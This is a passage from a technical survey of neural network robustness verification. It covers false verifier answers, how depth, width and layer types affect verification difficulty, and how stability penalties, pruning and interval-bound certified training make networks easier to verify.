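Troxell and colleagues observed false answers of this kind when they computed the exact critical radius with a mixed-integer program and set ε to 0.999 times that value. Several verifiers reported counterexamples, although none exist at that radius. Across the study's 225 queries, all robust by construction, Marabou gave five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT gave none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerance. The solver used to compute the critical radius also has a tolerance, so the known answers become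 less certain as ε approaches that radius.

Running the network on a reported counterexample exposes most false alarms, but there is no equally simple check for a false proof. When the group tested radii just above the critical one, a verifier wrongly declared some queries robust because of a bug in the part that checked several possible violations in turn, which kept only the last result. The developers have since fixed the bug.

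Most benchmarks have no known answers that could be used to detect such mistakes. According to Troxell and colleagues, the field's annual competition takes a majority vote when verifiers disagree because of numerical tolerance, so the recorded answer to a query this close to the boundary may be wrong.

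## Depth, width and architecture

Two networks can have the same critical radius for an input, yet a verifier may take far longer near that radius on one than on the other. Much of the difference comes from architecture, which affects how loose the bounds are, how many neurons the verifier may have to split and how long each subproblem takes.

### What extra neurons cost

A wider layer has more neurons that may be unstable, and every unstable neuron is a candidate for splitting. Trying every candidate and keeping the best usually gives the smallest search, but takes far too long with thousands of candidates. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) trained a second neural network to imitate this method. On convolutional networks, the trained network roughly halved both the number of branches and the time compared with the best hand-designed rule.

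Subproblems also take longer to solve on larger networks. Bunel and colleagues tested two convolutional digit classifiers with the same layout. Each linear program took 0.17 seconds on the network with 1,226 neurons and more than 2 seconds on the one with 4,804. They describe the growth as exponential, but two network sizes are too few to establish this, and quadratic growth would fit about as well.

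The computation needed for linear bound propagation grows faster with width than with depth. To bound the n neurons of layer k in a fully connected network, the verifier multiplies n × n matrices back through the earlier layers, which takes about kn³ multiplications. Over L layers, the total is about L²n³/2, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. If the total number of neurons N = Ln stays fixed, the total is about N³/(2L), so a deeper network needs less computation per pass, but its bounds are usually looser.

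### How bounds loosen from layer to layer

Let rⱼ be the width of neuron j's output range, meaning its upper bound minus its lower bound. Interval arithmetic then gives neuron i in the next layer a pre-activation range of width

Rᵢ = Σ |wᵢⱼ| rⱼ

The neuron's output range has width Rᵢ if the neuron is always active, 0 if it is always inactive, and uᵢ, its upper bound, if it is unstable. The same formula then uses these widths to compute the ranges in the next layer. If all the incoming ranges have the same width, the new range is Σ|wᵢⱼ| times as wide. Ranges can therefore grow from layer to layer when the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to more than 1, and they must shrink when the sum is below 1.

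An extreme example shows how width adds to this growth. Suppose n neurons all output the same value x, which lies in [1, 2], and each neuron in the next layer adds half of these outputs and subtracts the other half. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−n/2, n/2]. After ReLU, the range is [0, n/2], and another layer with the same weights gives [−n²/4, n²/4]. With ten neurons per layer, the bounds reach ±5, ±25 and ±125 in successive layers, although every neuron in these layers computes zero. Linear bound propagation avoids this error here because x cancels when the verifier substitutes backwards.

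With random weights, each layer of n neurons multiplies the ranges by about √(n/2) relative to the typical size of the pre-activations, as estimated in the section on input dimension. The table applies this estimate to 256 neurons arranged in layers of equal width.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Growth per layer | Total growth by the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 128 | 8 | 8 |
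| 4 | 64 | 5.7 | 181 |
| 8 | 32 | 4 | 16,384 |

Depth loosens interval bounds much more than width does. Each extra layer of width n multiplies the total growth by √(n/2), while doubling the width of every layer raises the growth per layer by a factor of only 1.4.

Tighter methods remove much of this growth. Bunel and colleagues found that a mixed-integer solver was much slower on ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers, when it started from interval bounds rather than linear-programming bounds. Recomputing the hidden neurons' bounds as the region shrank also improved the output bound more on a deep ACAS Xu network than on a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions.

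### Changing one factor at a time

To separate the effects of size, Bunel and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The inputs were principal components, which summarise the main ways the images vary. The base network had 10 inputs and four hidden layers of 25 neurons, and its property held with a margin of 1,000. Each of the other queries changed one of these settings, for 27 queries in all. They gave several verifiers, including BaBSR and a mixed-integer solver, two hours per query on one processor core.

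| Factor | Values | Test accuracy | Reported effect on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 to 784 | 87.3–98.8% | Harder with more inputs |
| Neurons per layer | 10 to 100 | 95.8–96.1% | Harder with more neurons |
| Hidden layers | 2 to 7 | 95.2–96.1% | No conclusion stated |
| Margin | −10,000 to 10,000 | 96.1% | Hardest near zero |

Almost all the verifiers showed similar trends, which Bunel and colleagues take as a sign that the difficulty is intrinsic to the queries and not specific to one verifier. They attribute the effect of width to wider networks having more ReLUs.

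The width experiment is fairly well controlled because accuracy barely changed, but it covers only five networks. The input experiment is less well controlled because the network with five inputs was also a much worse classifier. A fixed margin of 1,000 may not keep the difficulty constant, because separately trained networks can have outputs of different scales, and relaxation error grows with that scale. Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from so few queries.

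Their TwinStream set, the artificial networks on which input splitting did worst, controls the function instead. Each of its 81 networks contains two identical copies of a random network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a positive constant. The output always equals that constant, so the property that it is positive holds at every radius, and the difficulty comes entirely from the network's internal structure and the verifier's failure to track it. The mixed-integer solver did best on this set. Branch-and-bound did poorly when it recomputed all hidden bounds by linear programming, because this took so long, and did better when it recomputed only one layer's bounds.

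### GDVB and later tests

Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) began *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* with similar trials. They trained each network ten times and used Planet, Ehlers's verifier, to check 100 robustness properties. Planet's running time rose as four-layer networks grew from 16 to 256 neurons in total. It also rose when the total stayed at 256 and the number of layers increased from one to two to four, as the table of interval growth suggests. In one trial, Bunel and colleagues' verifier, BaB, answered more queries as the number of inputs grew, contrary to their own results.

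Xu and colleagues looked for cases where a factor made a difference, so these trials show that each factor can matter but not how much it usually does. The factors may also interact, and testing every combination would take too long. Their generator, GDVB, therefore uses a covering array, a set of combinations in which every pair of settings from different factors occurs at least once. Three factors with two settings each then require four networks instead of eight.

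GDVB starts from a large network and produces variants with different numbers of neurons, convolutional layers, fully connected layers and inputs. It also varies the scale of the inputs and the size and position of the region. Each variant learns to imitate the original, which keeps differences in accuracy small. Xu and colleagues generated 30 queries from a digit classifier with 48,074 neurons and 44 from DAVE-2, a steering network with 82,669 neurons. They trained each variant five times and ran nine verifiers with a four-hour limit.

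On the digit queries, the verifier Neurify solved an average of 22 and Planet 7, while Reluplex solved 3.2 and BaB 0.2. On the steering queries, even Neurify solved only 19.2 of 44. Reluplex could handle several fully connected layers but performed poorly on convolutional layers and large networks, where Planet did better. A covering array exposes such contrasts between verifiers well, but it is less suited to measuring each factor's separate effect because it tests few combinations and changes several factors at once.

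Many queries of this kind are easier for newer verifiers. Duong and colleagues used GDVB to generate 608 queries on 38 networks, and only 90 remained after the 200-second screening described earlier.

A more recent test by Troxell and colleagues found almost no effect of width. In their networks with one hidden layer and tenth-power activations, α,β-CROWN proved all 25 queries as the layer grew from 50 to 500 neurons, and the average time stayed between 6 and 8 seconds. Raising the power from 16 to 22 had a larger effect, increasing timeouts from none to three out of five. However, these networks have no later hidden layers whose bounds a wider layer could loosen, and the queries may have been too easy for width to matter.

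### Layer types at equal neuron count

In Bunel and colleagues' larger digit classifier, each of the 3,136 neurons in the first convolutional layer takes input from at most 16 pixels. The layer therefore has about 50,000 connections, compared with 2.5 million if every neuron were connected to all 784 pixels. With fewer connections, each subproblem takes less computation, and bounds grow more slowly because Σ|w| has fewer terms. A neuron in the second layer has 256 inputs instead of 3,136, which reduces the growth from 40-fold to 11-fold under the random-weight estimate. Tighter ranges also leave fewer neurons apparently unstable. Sparse weights in a fully connected layer, which some training methods produce, have similar advantages.

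Convolution can also make branch-and-bound less effective, because each neuron affects only part of the next layer and splitting it may tighten the output bound only slightly. Bunel and colleagues found that splits in the sparsest layer were often ineffective, and BaBSR avoids them until the other candidates offer little improvement. Xu and colleagues compared convolutional and fully connected networks with equal numbers of neurons and found that the number of properties an incomplete verifier settled depended on the layer type.

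Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, adds decisions that a count of ReLU neurons leaves out. The larger of two values is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The extra ReLU is unstable if either value could be the larger. A window of four values needs three such comparisons, so pooling a layer of 3,136 neurons in windows of four can add 2,352 unstable ReLUs. It also loosens the bounds. The relaxation in Planet uses the constraint

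y ≤ Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ) + max lᵢ

If all four values lie in [0, 1], this constraint alone allows the maximum to be as high as 4. If one value's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of the others, that value is always the maximum, and max pooling adds no difficulty. Average pooling is linear, so it never adds unstable neurons.

After training, batch normalisation rescales and shifts each pre-activation by fixed constants. A verifier can merge these constants into the neighbouring weights and biases, so the operation adds no neurons or computation. It can still affect how many neurons are unstable, because the shift moves pre-activations towards or away from zero. Layer normalisation computes its mean and scale from each input, so it is not affine and needs its own relaxation, which makes the bounds looser and the subproblems slower to solve.

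A skip connection adds a block's input h to its output F(h). It creates no new ReLUs and adds little computation, so it affects the difficulty of a query mainly through the bounds. If F(h) = −h/2, the sum is h/2, and its true range is half as wide as that of h. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent and makes the range 1.5 times as wide. Linear bound propagation can combine the terms before computing the range, but unstable neurons inside F make the cancellation less exact. Troxell and colleagues leave tests on residual networks to future work.

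### Why size alone misleads

Networks that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. Bunel and colleagues tested their larger digit classifier at radii from 0.14 to 0.175 and the smaller one from 0.11 to 0.14, because the larger was more robust. Comparing average times on the two sets would mix the effects of size, radius and robustness. Even with the architecture fixed, the number of properties Planet could settle changed when Xu and colleagues trained one network ten times from different starting weights.

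Limiting the width does not guarantee easy queries either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer, because such a network computes a monotone function with few pieces. But verification becomes hard at roughly the width where networks can represent complicated functions.

Conversely, a deep network can be easy to verify. Troxell and colleagues built 50 queries on deep convolutional networks in which each layer multiplies the size of any perturbation by at most λ < 1. After D layers, a change of at most ε in each pixel has shrunk to at most λᴰε. With λ = 0.5 and 20 layers, this is less than a millionth of ε. The property holds if the margin at the original input exceeds the largest effect this remaining change can have on the output.

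Interval arithmetic captures the same shrinkage, because a convolution can magnify a change by at most the largest Σ|w| of any neuron. If all the layers shrink perturbations, interval arithmetic can prove the property without splitting, even if many neurons are unstable. All five verifiers that Troxell and colleagues tested proved all 50 queries, in average times from 2 to 232 seconds. A skip connection around each layer would remove this guarantee. With λ = 0.5, each layer could multiply a change by up to 1.5 instead of 0.5, and perturbations could grow more than 3,000-fold over 20 layers. These networks are artificial, and a useful classifier cannot suppress every change in its input so strongly.

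Another of their constructions makes the size of most of the network irrelevant. Its first layers replace each input coordinate x with

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

where the coordinate's whole range lies between α and β. Both ReLUs are then inactive, and the result is always t. Every later neuron receives constant inputs, so none is unstable, however large the rest of the network is. Four of the verifiers proved all five such queries, in under six seconds on average, and nnenum did not support the networks.

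A third construction shows that convolutional networks can also be hard to verify. It uses pairs of neurons that compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c) from the same value s. Because b > c, the first output minus the second is never negative. But if s lies in [−1, 1], b = 0.1 and c = −0.1, bounding each neuron separately with intervals allows a difference as low as −0.9. α,β-CROWN proved only 36 of these 46 queries with ten minutes for each.

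Low sensitivity to the input helps only if the verifier's bounds reflect it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested ESBMC, a software verifier, on 108 queries about networks with two hidden layers and a built-in limit on their sensitivity. ESBMC answered only 16 queries, 10 of them on the smallest networks, which had four neurons per layer. The other six answers, on wider networks, were all counterexamples rather than proofs.

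## Training and pruning methods that keep neurons stable

Two networks with the same architecture can have very different numbers of unstable neurons around the same input, because stability also depends on the weights and biases. Training can therefore make a network easier to verify. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues tried this in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, and their method is a baseline for several later ones.

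### A penalty for unstable neurons

For a neuron with bounds l and u, the product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 if the neuron is stable and −1 if it is unstable. Subtracting this product from the training loss would penalize unstable neurons, but it would not guide training toward stable ones. Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, and the product is flat except where a bound crosses zero, where it jumps.

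Xiao and colleagues replaced the product with a smooth approximation and added this penalty for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The penalty is close to 1 when u·l is far below zero and close to −1 when it is far above. Its slopes are

−l·s with respect to u, and −u·s with respect to l, where s = 1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)

An unstable neuron has a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Training reduces the penalty by raising l and lowering u. Each bound moves at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so the bound nearer zero moves faster. For the range [−0.2, 2], the lower bound rises at a rate of 1.42 while the upper bound falls at 0.14, so the neuron tends to become always active. For [−1, 1], the two rates are equal, and the penalty narrows the range without favouring the active or inactive state.

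The push almost disappears for very wide ranges. If the range is [−10, 10], then u·l = −100 and s is practically zero, so the penalty has almost no effect on a neuron that greatly loosens the bounds. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* instead penalises the smaller of −l and u, which is how far the neuron is from being stable. The slope of that penalty does not shrink as the range widens.

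Xiao and colleagues computed the bounds by interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training. Its bounds are loose, however, so the penalty also falls on some stable neurons. In the third layer of one digit classifier, interval arithmetic classified 70 neurons as unstable, while linear programming classified 32. A tighter version of interval arithmetic, which substitutes the formulas of always-active neurons into the next layer so that shared terms can cancel, classified 43.

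Tighter bounds during training can greatly reduce the number of unstable neurons and the solving time. At ε = 0.2, a network trained with tighter bounds had 108 unstable neurons and an average solving time of 1.1 seconds. A network trained with plain interval bounds had 217 unstable neurons and averaged 8.5 seconds, similar to the 198 neurons and 9.4 seconds of a network trained without the stability penalty.

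### Results for the penalty

The first experiments used small convolutional digit classifiers at ε = 0.1 and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Each row of the table adds one step to those above it. Most of the preparation time is spent computing neuron bounds.

| Step added | Test accuracy | Proved robust | Apparently unstable | Solving time (s) | Preparation time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
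| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 | 651 |
| Penalty on weight size | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 | 79 |
| Removing tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 | 19 |
| Removing rarely needed ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others because it covers 100 images with a limit of one hour each, while they cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes each. In the first row, the verifier neither proved nor refuted 77 per cent of the queries, and these account for at least 2,770 seconds of the 2,970-second average. With a two-minute limit, the average could not have exceeded 120 seconds. The large rise in the share of proved images, despite the much shorter limit, is better evidence of improvement than the fall in average time.

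In the last row of the table, the stability penalty made solving 13 times as fast. At ε = 0.2 and 0.3, it made solving about eight and four times as fast, and in all three cases accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A stronger penalty at ε = 0.1 reduced the number of unstable neurons to 16 per cent of the number without a penalty and made solving 65 times as fast, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. These figures exclude preparation time. Including it reduces the 13-fold speedup to about threefold, because with the penalty, computing bounds takes most of the total time.

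On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the trade-off was much worse. At ε = 8/255, the penalty reduced the number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and raised the share of images proved robust from 7.09 to 20.27 per cent, but accuracy fell from 50.69 to 40.45 per cent.

The penalty may also have made this network less robust, even though the verifier proved robustness on more images. Attacks and the verifier together show that the regularised network is robust on between 20.27 and 22.74 per cent of the images, and the network without the penalty on between 7.09 and 31.28 per cent. Most of the additional proofs could therefore come from queries that the verifier had previously left open.

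### Why sparse weights help

The second step in the table, usually called ℓ₁-regularisation, adds a small multiple of the sum of the absolute values of all weights to the loss. This drives many weights close to zero. Xiao and colleagues then set every weight with an absolute value below 0.001 to zero.

Sparse weights could help verification by making more neurons stable or by making the linear programs smaller. The first effect follows from the first-layer rule, because ℓ₁-regularisation reduces Σ|wᵢ|. The number of unstable neurons fell by two thirds, but the weights also became sparser, so the two effects cannot be separated using the first two rows.

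The next step, removing tiny weights, comes closer to isolating the second effect. It left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged, at 503 instead of 505, but nearly halved solving time and cut preparation time by three quarters, probably because the linear programs were smaller. Nearly all the saving in solving time came from queries that had previously reached the time limit, as the share of queries left unsolved fell from 13.8 to 5.8 per cent.

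Xiao and colleagues removed rarely needed ReLUs, replacing a neuron's output with zero if it was active on fewer than 10 per cent of the training images, and with its pre-activation if it was inactive on fewer than 10 per cent. This reduced both the number of unstable neurons and the solving time by about 45 per cent.

Some queries remained slow even with few unstable neurons and sparse weights, and Xiao and colleagues did not identify the cause. A plausible explanation is that the radius was close to the critical one.

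### Comparing 18 training methods

In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of stabilising neurons to find out how far such gains extend to other verifiers. The first is Xiao and colleagues' penalty. The second, bias shaping, changes only a neuron's bias. If the neuron's range is [−0.2, 2.2], adding 0.2 to the bias shifts the range to [0, 2.4], so the neuron is always active. The third, stable pruning, removes nearly stable neurons by setting their weights and bias to zero, then relies on further training to recover the lost accuracy.

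They combined each method with six ways of estimating stability during training, for 18 combinations. Four of the six compute bounds. The other two only check sample inputs, so they can miss a neuron that changes phase elsewhere in the region.

Xu and colleagues ran the tests with three branch-and-bound verifiers, α,β-CROWN, nnenum and MN-BaB, and allowed five minutes per query. They trained every network five times and chose radii at which proofs and counterexamples were about equally common, so that quick bounds or attacks would not settle most queries.

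On a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best combination raised the share of stable neurons by 55 percentage points without reducing accuracy. With two hidden layers, the gain was 26 points. A convolutional classifier of colour photographs gained only about one point, because most of its neurons were already stable.

Without loss of accuracy, the number of solved verification queries also rose by up to 5.9 times, and the largest speedup was 14-fold. Giving up about one point of accuracy raised the largest speedup to more than 30-fold.

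These are the best results from many combinations, and no combination was best for every network and verifier, so the gain from one chosen in advance will probably be smaller. The speedups also exclude runs that reached the time limit. Retraining can also change an input's critical radius, so a radius that was hard for the original network may be easy for the new one for reasons that have little to do with stability.

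Most combinations added little to training time, but Xiao and colleagues' penalty with the tightest bounds made training more than five times as long on the smaller digit classifier and was impractical on the convolutional network.

### Training without neuron bounds

Liu and colleagues avoid computing bounds during training. For each image, their method searches the ε-box for a second input on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, then penalises the difference. Comparing phases directly would again give a flat loss, so they measure the angle between each layer's pre-activation vectors for the two inputs. A small angle does not guarantee that a neuron is stable throughout the box, so the verifier still has to prove stability.

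They compared their method with Xiao and colleagues' on three convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers, tuning both methods to reach similar accuracy. The table gives results for 200 queries per network at ε = 2/255, with α,β-CROWN limited to 180 seconds. The times exclude queries with counterexamples.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Stable neurons | Proved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Stability penalty | 69.3% | 60.9% | 44.5% | 44 |
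| Small | Consistent behaviour | 69.0% | 77.6% | 46.0% | 38 |
| Medium | Stability penalty | 74.4% | 49.4% | 41.5% | 77 |
| Medium | Consistent behaviour | 74.0% | 56.8% | 45.5% | 55 |
| Large | Stability penalty | 78.0% | 21.9% | 2.5% | 177 |
| Large | Consistent behaviour | 77.0% | 80.1% | 25.6% | 126 |

The difference is modest on the two smaller networks and large on the third. Greater robustness may explain part of the difference, because the large network trained for consistent behaviour withstood an attack on 66.7 per cent of the images, compared with 61.2 per cent for the other large network.

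A verifier can still fail on a network with a high share of stable neurons. On a large digit classifier with about 48,000 neurons, Liu and colleagues' method kept 52.5 per cent of them stable at ε = 0.3, which left about 23,000 unstable. The other training methods produced almost no stable neurons. α,β-CROWN proved nothing on any of these networks within two minutes.

A verifier can even prove more properties of a network with fewer stable neurons. At ε = 0.2, two forms of adversarial training produced versions of a smaller digit classifier with 35 and 66 per cent stable neurons. The verifier proved 89.5 per cent of the properties for the first and 86.7 per cent for the second, probably because the first was more robust.

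### Pruning and replacing neurons after training

Pruning usually means removing the weights with the smallest absolute values and retraining the network to recover its accuracy. In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the convolutional weights from small residual networks. They trained ten networks at each pruning level and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

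For digits at ε = 0.008, the verifier proved an average of 22.3 properties without pruning and 25.1 with 40 per cent of the weights removed. The standard deviations between networks were 20.5 and 24.8, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Removing 80 per cent of the weights did clearer harm, reducing the average at ε = 0.006 from 81.6 to 51.2.

On images of Martian frost, by contrast, removing 70 per cent raised the average from 77.3 to 82.1 at the smallest radius but made no difference at the largest. Le and Cao conclude that the best level of pruning depends on the dataset, though their data support this only weakly.

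Pruning the smallest weights may do little for stability because they contribute least to Σ|wᵢ|. If the absolute weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, removing the smallest 40 per cent lowers the sum by only 16 per cent. Retraining can also enlarge the remaining weights. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, instead make a trained network sparser by solving an optimisation problem with robustness constraints. The verifier proved robustness for up to 24 times as many samples as on the original networks when the task was detecting epileptic seizures, and up to 34 times as many when it was detecting irregular heartbeats. Liu and colleagues warn that this method may be too slow for large networks.

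Linearity grafting replaces a ReLU with a linear function, which needs neither a split nor a relaxation. For a neuron whose input z lies in [−1, 1], z/2 + 1/4 differs from the ReLU by at most 0.25. The earliest version chose neurons that were often unstable and seemed unimportant. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, argue that the main benefit comes from removing relaxation error, not from having fewer unstable neurons. Their method therefore favours unstable neurons with wide ranges and large outgoing weights, because these neurons loosen the next layer's bounds the most.

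### Does the proof apply to the original network?

Retraining, pruning and grafting all change the function the network computes. As Duong and colleagues point out, verifying the altered network does not verify the original. This matters if the original is already in use or the change lowers accuracy too much, but not if the developer deploys the altered network.

A robustness proof for a pruned network can sometimes carry over to the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) considers an original and a pruned network whose scores for each class differ by at most τ throughout the region. The original may score the correct class up to τ lower and a wrong class up to τ higher, so its margin can be up to 2τ smaller. If the pruned network's margin is above 2τ throughout the region, the original is robust too. For example, a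 proved margin of 0.5 is enough when τ = 0.2, but not when τ = 0.3. Finding τ is difficult because bounding the difference between the two networks over the whole region is itself a verification problem.

Counterexamples are easier to transfer from a pruned network to the original, since the verifier only has to run the original network on them. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) searches a pruned network for inputs that the original also misclassifies. In most cases this was faster than searching the original directly, even without retraining the pruned network. Retraining generally took more time than the search saved, unless many queries could share the retrained network.

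### Reductions that preserve the function

REDNet, a reduction method by Zhong and colleagues, deletes neurons that are inactive throughout the input region and merges those that are active throughout it. The network's outputs stay the same inside that region. Merging works because the active neurons' combined contribution to each neuron in the next layer is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so a single new neuron can compute it. If k active neurons feed a layer of n neurons, n new ones can replace them.

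In Zhong and colleagues' example, three active neurons contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to one output, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. This sum ranges from −1 to 3, and a ReLU would set its negative values to zero. The method therefore adds 1 to the new neuron's bias, which shifts the range to [0, 4], and subtracts 1 at the output. It works backwards from the last hidden layer because the output layer is usually small and each reduced layer limits the size of the one before it.

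The reduced network matches the original only within the query's input region, so each query needs its own reduction. This took between 0.1 and 3.5 seconds on average, depending on the network. On 12 networks, excluding falsified properties, α,β-CROWN proved 346 properties with reduction and 335 without it, with a limit of five minutes per property. It ran 1.52 times as fast on average with reduction.

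These results also show that stable neurons add little to solving time relative to their number. The largest network shrank from 286,820 neurons to an average of 7,207, a 40-fold reduction, but verification became only 2.5 times as fast. REDNet makes each subproblem smaller but keeps every unstable neuron, so the verifier still has the same phases to decide.

In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2025) shrink a network during verification while still proving the property for the original. They report that verification time falls by about as much as the number of neurons. This suggests that the benefit of a smaller network depends on how much time the verifier spends processing neurons rather than branching.

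It may also be possible to reduce branching without making any neuron stable. *SART* (2026) argues that a mixed-integer model does not need a separate binary variable for each unstable neuron. In the three-neuron example, the first two neurons are truly unstable but have opposite phases, so one binary variable a can describe both, with a for the first and 1 − a for the second.

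## Why certifiably trained networks are easier to verify

Certified training computes the loss from the kind of bounds that a verifier uses, whereas a stability penalty adds a separate term to the loss. Certified training can greatly reduce solving time. Tjeng and colleagues reported 3.5 seconds per query after certified training, compared with 136 seconds after adversarial training on the same architecture.

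### What each loss rewards

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For an input with correct class t and scores yᵢ, this loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ))

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. The loss is small when the correct class scores well above all the others.

Ordinary training computes this loss at the training image. Training for robustness would ideally use the highest loss anywhere in the ε-box, but finding it is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which is a lower bound on that maximum, while certified training uses output bounds to compute an upper bound.

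Suppose a neuron reads two neighbouring pixels that nearly always have the same value v. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give v, and so do weights of 5 and −4. Ordinary training has almost no tendency to favour either pair, but changing each pixel by up to ε can move the first sum by at most ε and the second by as much as 9ε. Adversarial training favours the first pair if the larger movement reduces the margin.

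However, adversarial training does not account for errors that exist only in the bounds. In the earlier example of ten neurons with identical outputs, the next layer always computes zero, so no attack can change its output, but interval arithmetic gives a range of ±5. Training with a loss computed from interval bounds can favor weights that avoid this error.

### Training with interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that training on interval bounds could produce large networks with proofs of robustness. Their method represents each range by a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, μ is the training image and every entry of r is ε. A layer with weight matrix W and bias b changes them to

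new μ = Wμ + b

new r = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU step is the same as in verification.

At the output, it takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each wrong class. These worst-case scores may not occur together at any real input, but the loss they give is a valid upper bound. The training loss is

L = κ × (loss at the image) + (1 − κ) × (loss at the worst-case scores)

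The gradient of L then determines how to adjust the weights. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then gradually lowers κ to about 0.5 and raises ε to its target. Gowal and colleagues found that ε had to be raised gradually.

The bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small digit classifier, training with them took 3.5 seconds per epoch, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for an earlier method based on linear relaxation.

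To see how this loss affects stability, take a neuron in the last hidden layer with pre-activation range [μ − r, μ + r], and let c be the weight of its output in the margin over one wrong class. Its contribution to the lower bound on that margin is

c × max(0, μ − r)  if c > 0

c × max(0, μ + r)  if c < 0

If c is negative, training can raise the bound by lowering μ or r until μ + r reaches zero and the neuron is always inactive. If c is positive and the neuron is always active, raising μ or lowering r improves the bound and moves the range further above zero. If c is positive and the neuron is unstable, it contributes zero, and small changes to its range don't affect the bound. But the same neuron may have a negative weight in the margin over another wrong class, which pushes it towards inactivity.

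Training therefore pushes neurons more strongly towards the inactive phase. This agrees with earlier findings, cited in *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), that interval training systematically deactivates neurons.

The loss also penalises large weights. In the first layer, r = ε Σ|wᵢ|, so reducing r acts similarly to ℓ₁-regularisation, and the effect grows with ε and with the neuron's influence on the margin. The ordinary training loss has no term that depends on r.

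### How interval training tightens the bounds

Certified training changes more than the width of the ranges. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains all the true outputs divided by the width of the box computed by interval arithmetic. A tightness of 1 means interval arithmetic is exact.

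For two layers without ReLU, |W₂W₁| determines the radius of the smallest box, and |W₂||W₁| determines the interval radius. These are equal only if all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. If two paths contribute 3 and −2, their true effect is 1, but interval arithmetic adds the absolute values and gets 5, so the tightness is 0.2.

Random weights rarely satisfy this condition. At the start of training, tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, at about 0.056 for 500 neurons between two linear layers, and it falls exponentially with depth. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the weights, interval training increases tightness in linear networks. In ReLU networks, they measured tightness for boxes so small that no neuron changes phase, so their measurements reflect cancellation between weights but not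 the effect of unstable neurons.

At ε = 2/255, the tightness of interval bounds on a four-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier was 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after interval training. At ε = 8/255, it was 0.007 and 0.977, respectively. On this architecture, interval bounds are therefore almost useless after adversarial training but nearly exact after interval training.

A complete verifier then adds little to what interval arithmetic has already proved. On an interval-trained digit classifier at ε = 0.3, interval arithmetic alone proved robustness for 91.79 per cent of test images. Gowal and colleagues then ran a mixed-integer solver for up to ten minutes per image, which raised the share only to 91.95 per cent. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the solver made a larger difference, raising the share from 44.12 to 50.02 per cent.

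### Comparisons at the same architecture and radius

Mao, Balauca and Vechev estimated how many neurons are truly unstable by running 50 random perturbations of each image through the network and counting the neurons that changed phase. Every neuron counted this way is unstable, but sampling can miss others, so the count is a lower bound. On digit classifiers, both adversarial and certified training greatly reduced the count compared with ordinary training. At ε = 0.1, interval training gave about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a recent form of adversarial training.

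For the certifiably trained networks, the sampled counts of unstable neurons were very close to the upper bounds from interval arithmetic. The apparent count is therefore close to the true count, which is unusual for a method as loose as interval arithmetic.

The same study trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and ran the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB on the resulting networks. The table covers adversarial training and two forms of certified training at ε = 2/255. CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and a tighter linear relaxation for the output. The last column is the share of images that neither an attack nor the verifier resolved.

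| Training | Standard accuracy | Withstood attack | Proved robust | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72% |
| Interval | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.28% | 57.11% | 0.17% |

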